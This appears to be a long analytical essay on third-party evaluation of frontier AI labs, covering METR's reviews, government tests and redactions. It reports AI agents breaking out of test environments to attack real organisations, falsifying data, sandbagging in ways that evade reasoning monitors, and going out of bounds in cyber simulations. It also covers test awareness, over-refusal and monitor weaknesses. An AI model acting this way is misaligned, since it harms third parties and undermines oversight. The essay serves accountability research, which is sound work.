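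METR focused more on what the model could do than on whether it would misbehave. It did notice cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, some in incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI catches and reports obvious misbehaviour, it would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

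This argument is reasonable, but it makes behaviour in tests hard to interpret. A clean result could mean that the developer fixed the problem or that the model hides it better. METR writes that a traditional test before release cannot settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems. METR had already begun to move away from testing one model at a time. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of whole companies.

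METR also disclosed that, under its contract, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review covered only confidentiality and intellectual property, and the review did not change any of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's restraint is weak evidence of how it would handle a damaging finding, because METR's conclusions were mostly favourable.

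### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model that fitted the pattern METR had described. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its chain of thought revealed less about what it was doing. This does not show that Astra hides misbehaviour, but it makes evidence from outsiders more valuable. The system card summarises several outside tests:

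| Tester | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Behaviour in simulated cybersecurity tasks | Malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the instructions clearly ruled out internet access |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards | 57.8% on a virology test, its highest score yet for a model |
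| Irregular | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% |
| Four unnamed companies | Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

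The UK result shows why it helps to let outsiders design their own tests. OpenAI had given Astra very hard cybersecurity tasks with a tempting target outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked the target, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not prove Astra would respect every boundary. UK AISI designed a simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs. It wrote malicious code for other people's software and created fake identities, although everything it attacked was simulated.

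OpenAI published this finding in the alignment section of the system card. But its opening list of "the most important things to know" says that Astra is better at "staying within its authorized scope" and does not mention the UK result. Both statements can be true, because the summary of the UK test does not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, someone who read only the overview would get a more favorable impression than someone who read the whole document.

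SecureBio's virology score, by contrast, comes close to confirming one of OpenAI's own results. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio and reported 55.8% correct, or 63.1% if refusals counted as correct. SecureBio left refusals out and got 57.8%. Leaving them out of OpenAI's results gives about 60%, and on a test of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. Human virologists averaged 22.1%.

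OpenAI reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the company's prompts about severe biological misuse, but SecureBio found that the version with safeguards refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the requests they used and in what they counted as a safe answer, and SecureBio has noted that answers short of a refusal vary in how risky they are. A developer that writes both the rules and the test can score nearly 100% even if an outside expert would have set the rules differently. SecureBio also found that Astra wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

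Four companies failed to find a serious jailbreak, which is encouraging, especially since they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt and an ordinary attacker cannot. However, OpenAI set the criteria for what counted as a serious jailbreak and doesn't say who the companies were or how many hours they spent, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

Irregular reported that it ran its tests without access to the public internet. This precaution matters because a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had earlier left test systems connected to the internet while Claude models attacked supposedly simulated targets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

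### Government institutes compared with contracted testers

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Unlike a contractor, it does not need the developers' business, but it still hasn't always had enough time or access. It could not finish testing how easily people can monitor Astra during long tasks, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In some of its long cybersecurity runs, up to 80% of the expected reasoning summaries were missing.

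UK AISI had a more serious problem with GPT-5.5 in April, when it was unable to verify a fix to the model's safeguards. Its experts had found a universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests, in six hours. The finding led OpenAI to change the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that, without UK AISI's verification, the public had only OpenAI's word for it. This is slightly too strong, since OpenAI cited other outsiders, but their results also reached the public through OpenAI.

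The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on companies' permission to test models before release. Hashim points out that neither institute can make a company act on its findings. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is less independent of politicians than a non-profit is. In April, Transformer relayed a report that the department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director, then changed its mind during his onboarding. A government tester can come under pressure from its own government as well as from developers, though this episode doesn't show that politics affected any test.

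Government testers may have more freedom to publish, but it is unclear whether similar terms apply to them, because OpenAI's contract excerpts refer to a "Supplier" and the company mentions its work with the two institutes separately. UK AISI publishes some of its results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises one set, in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The institute cautioned that its results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get the model to do.

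A private evaluator can avoid the developer's terms by waiting until a model is public, but by then the model is already in use, and the evaluator usually can't get answers about its training or influence the release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations. METR did three of them without company involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone can download. The list has no entry for GPT-6 Astra, and METR does not explain why.

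### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, is also a problem for both government institutes and private evaluators, and no contract can solve it. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would pass and then misbehave in real use.

Evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to discount good results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it thought such awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

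Apollo likewise said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model, at its highest reasoning effort, mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples.

Test awareness that Astra put into words could explain very little of the difference between its falsification rate and GPT-5.6 Sol's 36%. Suppose Astra mentioned a test in half of the 10,000 runs in which it had a chance to falsify data, and falsified nothing in those. Its 17 falsifications would then all come from the other 5,000 runs, a rate of only 0.34%. Either Astra really behaves better in this situation, or it often recognised the test without writing that down.

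The second possibility is hard to rule out because Astra can do more without visible reasoning than earlier models. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48%. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

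OpenAI tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance by telling Astra to underperform and hide it. On questions about dangerous knowledge, an AI monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions in this test, and there is no sign that it underperforms like this on its own. But the result means that reading the model's reasoning, which helped METR clear GPT-5 of deliberate underperformance, would provide much weaker evidence about Astra.

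Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's cybersecurity simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as simulated, the 12% rate would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card. It noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated does little to protect real systems.

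A model that often suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently in tests. It may consider the possibility without believing it, and evaluators would also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in real use. Astra mentioned a test in half of Apollo's samples. If it also did so in half of its real work, the suspicion could hardly explain a difference in behaviour between tests and real use. If it did so in only 1% of its real work, its good behaviour in the runs where it mentioned a test would show little about how it treats customers.

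Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, measured the effect on behaviour directly. In August 2026, its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, though the average effects were small. Because only the user's apparent identity changed, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a remark in a model's reasoning. However, the method measures only the difference between identities, so a model that took all of them for tests could show no difference.

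Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer models. A tester who counted such remarks might conclude that newer models no longer recognise users.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do when the models don't detect that they are being watched. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. This is a good reason to keep testing before release, though samples from real use would show whether the earlier tests had predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

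OpenAI has tried a compromise, replaying real work with a new model. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra produce the rest while another AI system simulated the tools. A judge model asked to pick the real version from each pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about the same when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned a test, although this could not exclude cases in which a model detected a possible test without mentioning it. To run the same experiment, an outside evaluator would need the company's private records of what its staff and their AI agents had done.

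## Reviewing a company's risk report from the inside

Some outsiders can see a company's private records. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in little more than a year its access grew from drafts and written answers to eleven weeks with internal data and staff. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's evidence supported that conclusion and whether readers could tell how close the company had come to its own limits.

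### Two early reviews

Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting a backdoor in code or corrupting a future model's training data. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex work to carry out such sabotage, could not reliably hide its actions, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

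METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broke Anthropic's case into 16 claims and graded the reasoning and information behind them. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main doubt was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't plan a complex scheme without leaving signs that a monitor would catch, but METR thought simple reasoning about a bad goal might never appear in writing. METR also asked about things that testing the model could not reveal, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

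Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published review lists 12, three of them significant. The revisions improved the report, but the public saw only the revised version and couldn't judge how careful Anthropic had been before the outside review. In March and May 2026, METR addressed this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the original report and one of a revised version, and asking readers to rely on the review of the original.

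In the March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. That record is a sensible reason to believe the model was safe, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. A model able to do research without people could speed up work on weapons, or on AI itself, before anyone had suitable safeguards. Anthropic based its argument partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

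METR judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose that 15 employees answer and none of them thinks the model could do a researcher's job. Assuming a random sample and the usual 95% confidence level, the share of all staff who think it could might still be as high as 18%. If a sixteenth employee didn't answer, counting that person as a "no" would lower the limit only to 17%. But if that employee would have said yes, including the answer would mean the company could no longer write that nobody thought the model could do the job.

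Another reason for METR's doubt was that people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published the same month, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. A company could truthfully report either figure, and METR had tentative reasons to think even the answers about value were too high.

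METR also found that Anthropic had considered full automation of AI research in its argument but had overlooked the possibility that AI could help researchers work much faster before it could replace any of them.

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, but since the release it had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with an inadequate argument. That is still a problem, because a company that accepts weak arguments may also accept them for an unsafe model.

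After METR's review, Anthropic planned changes to the public report. METR assessed those changes too, and the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended a larger survey with better wording and finer answer options. It also recommended using other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

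### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, did say how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

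The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR summarises the July 2026 version of this threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, with the automation of research by AI as a plausible cause.

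METR received a private version of the August report, which gave a noticeably different impression from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculation using the private report's data and got 1.97 for one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

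The public sentence is defensible as literally true. Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, the company leaned towards an even lower figure, and 1.97 is less than 2. "Not yet" also suggests that the number was rising.

But the sentence would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.3, and it leaves out how close to the threshold the company thought it was and how unsure it was. In an invented example, two companies estimate their acceleration at 1.5 and 1.9, each with a standard error of 0.3. Both can write "not yet by a factor of 2", but the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 5% for the first company and 37% for the second. Most people asking whether a company is near a danger threshold would want to know about that difference.

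Protecting trade secrets is also a weak justification for this omission. A competitor who learned that the estimate was "just below 2, and plausibly above it" would know how much Anthropic benefited from AI, which may be useful, but not how to get the same benefit.

In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If this figure and the one in the August statement measure the same thing, they give a range of 1.5 to 2, and a reader would probably guess somewhere in the middle.

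In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small. But the second means that Anthropic may have met a condition in its own rules while telling the public that it hadn't.

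By then, Anthropic's public position had moved closer to METR's. According to Cotra, the company stated in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's verdict came nearly twelve weeks after the risk report and sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. A warning this late is of limited use if the developer has built stronger models in the meantime.

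### Twice as fast at what?

This is difficult partly because "faster research" can refer to several quantities that differ greatly in size. In October, Anthropic's staff answered informal Slack polls about how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12 times, Brinsa reports. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

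Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A month before the August report, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated from public data that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was no worse or wordier than before (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagreed.

Neither estimate contradicts Anthropic's statement, because a company's models can improve much more slowly than its researchers speed up. Cotra works through the reasons:

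- A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, the methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
- Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold improvement needs between four and nine times as much labour.
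- The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. After several months of rapid progress, the labour needed may be about ten times the old amount.

The result is close to the staff's own figure of 12, although Cotra calls it very uncertain. If the reasoning is roughly right, an employee could say "AI makes me ten times faster" while the company says "not yet by a factor of 2", and both could be correct. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had said which quantity it meant.

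### How METR measured the acceleration

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a separate study that METR published on the same day as its review. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. That is a little over half a year of work for one person, compared with the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra.

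METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. To put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated them from the day most employees got access. Mowshowitz says that the data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9.

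| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

According to Brinsa, the interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption moves the estimate across almost the whole range from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything had changed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

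METR suggested that the figure is lower with all developers' models either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress may also have been relatively slow before late 2025, and using that period as the baseline would make the later increase look larger than it was. In Cotra's summary, the threshold is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so progress at twice a slow rate might not meet it.

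The causes are less certain than the increase itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

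The 80% figure also affects how to read the August statement. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then by simple addition AI alone raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. So even in October, someone who accepted all of METR's central figures could still say that AI had not sped up progress by a factor of 2. But the same figures could cross Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the overall rate and requires only that AI is a plausible cause.

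These findings all concern well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it is unclear how far they apply to more complex work. Summaries can easily omit this limit. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the kind of task.

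METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models, so it could analyse the scores Anthropic supplied but did not independently test whether those scores were accurate.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although it gave METR more access overall than METR had expected. A cancelled check can hide more than a redaction because nobody knows what it would have found, so METR was right to disclose the cancellation.

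### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

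According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can argue about the 1.9 because METR published several ways to calculate it. The 80% is harder to dispute because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Outsiders also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further in the next year.

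The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert might have read the same material differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This is a better reason for secrecy than companies usually have. If the danger is that AI research accelerates too quickly, publishing instructions for accelerating it would increase the danger. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider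 cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served.

METR was more comfortable with the redactions in the 2025 pilot report, which it found small and reasonable. Anthropic had asked it to comment on their scope, their justification, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of some of the removed material. In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for its redactions without endorsing it.

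Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to private reviews. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check private records against agreed rules, but without such rules a private review gives the public an expert's opinion, which other experts need the evidence to dispute.

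A company could show the evidence to more people without publishing it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator could also study the same private material without first seeing METR's conclusions. If the two disagreed, readers would know that the conclusions depended heavily on judgement, even without seeing the evidence.

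### The terms for embedded evaluators

In October 2026, while METR was still working on this assessment, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It said it couldn't publish all the relevant information because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

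Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the arrangement in September. Krywko reports that evaluators could publish their findings, but that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

That last rule is valuable, but it protects findings better than it protects the evidence for them. Almost anything about how a company develops its models could be called proprietary, so a company could leave an unfavourable conclusion in place and remove the measurements behind it. Readers would then have to decide whether to believe an evaluator that could not show its evidence. METR has the right to disclose that important redactions were made, but readers still would not see the measurements.

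METR took no payment for the November assessment, in line with its usual policy. It used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data.

The new terms did not apply to everything METR published that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) fell under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes. METR (2026) also drafted a summary of its pre-release test for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, and Anthropic could review and edit that summary.

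### A review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which METR reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without giving them control of the final text. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

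METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the disclosure of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether other companies took part and then dropped out, and a company that expected to look bad had the most reason to leave. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

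METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the design and its smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims it can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because they are among the most useful things a review of four companies could offer.

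METR's agreements in 2026 gave companies quite different powers:

| Published work | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (METR) | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Withhold or anonymise non-public facts, or leave the pilot; no approval of the report |
| Review of the misalignment section (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact; Anthropic did neither |
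| Assessment of research acceleration (METR) | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR) | The model through an API, plus some information from Anthropic | Review and edit |

A company's formal powers over a review don't reliably predict how much the public learns from it. Anthropic had the power to veto the misalignment review but removed nothing from it, while most of the key evidence was removed from the assessment for which METR had much deeper access. This is partly because a reviewer who sees more confidential information can include more that the company will want to remove. Deeper access may therefore make METR's conclusions more reliable but harder for everyone else to check.

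### Whether a desk inside the company compromises the evaluator

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician and auditor, told Krywko that working alongside a company's staff makes it difficult for evaluators to be critical. They get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks, and the employees "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

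Chiodo also argues that auditors need people more than documents, since an auditor with a million files can accomplish as little as one with none. If both points are right, the contact with staff that makes an evaluator effective also threatens its independence. METR's work supports the point about needing people. Without interviews, METR would not have heard that staff disagreed about whether AI or hiring was the main cause of the acceleration.

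There is some evidence of the ties that worry the critics. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, then received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure is reassuring about this case, but it also shows that the company under review is a possible employer for its reviewers. An evaluator who hopes to work there may be reluctant to offend it, even before any job talks begin.

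The critics Krywko quoted also objected to the redactions. Chiodo said that a company that reserves the right to withhold things in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's rule against suppressing unfavourable findings answers part of this objection, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a fact is proprietary, and at present Anthropic makes that decision.

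SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw access whenever it likes, which is true even for evaluators who make no friends there. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. So far, Anthropic has not visibly punished METR for criticism. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and within five months Anthropic had given METR much deeper access. METR then published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold.

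This record is evidence against crude capture, in which an evaluator simply repeats what the company wants to hear. It is weaker evidence against a milder form, because METR has never publicly reported that an Anthropic model posed a high risk of catastrophe. That may well be because none did, but it leaves untested whether METR would publish such a finding and whether Anthropic would keep METR as a reviewer afterwards.

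Direct access to systems may reduce the problem, because a finding that an evaluator can demonstrate depends less on the evaluator's judgement or goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

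Chiodo's last requirement, that an audit team have someone to match every role on the development team, may be the hardest to meet. He reasons that auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. METR's two and a half full-time staff could not have come close to matching every role at a company of Anthropic's size, and even the six who now have employee-like access would have to choose which parts of the company to leave unexamined.

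## What incidents reveal that tests did not

An incident can expose a weakness that no test covered. During training or testing by developers and evaluators in 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) broke into real organisations' computer systems. These failures are evidence about whether developers can contain their models and notice when something goes wrong. Dates below are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

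| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When they knew | When affected parties heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI: 20 July | Hugging Face noticed by itself; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | OpenAI and, separately, outside researchers | OpenAI: weeks before September | Not reported | 4 September |
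| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Claude models break into outside systems (three incidents) | Months before disclosure | Anthropic | Late July | Date not given | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 does the same | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic | Not given | About two months later | 9 October |
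| Models act against real targets in a UK AISI test | 25–28 July | UK AISI | 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic's contractors use models without biological safeguards | May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic | Not given | No known victims | 14 August |

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had publicised an AI system that monitored its internal coding agents and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. Then in July, agents that it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The claim about monitoring may still have been true. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run its monitors on these tests. An outsider who had measured the monitor's accuracy would have missed this gap. To find it, they would have had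 to ask which activities OpenAI monitored.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different one.

It is hard to say when OpenAI knew, because some of its staff had known about the underlying behaviour for eight weeks before the company announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the same benchmark, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired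 it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had made the intrusion public and one day before OpenAI announced its role.

These dates also weaken an argument METR made in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, that a company which catches obvious misbehaviour would probably catch worse. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. Staff had noticed the milder behaviour, but nobody stopped it before it became worse.

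### METR's six days at OpenAI

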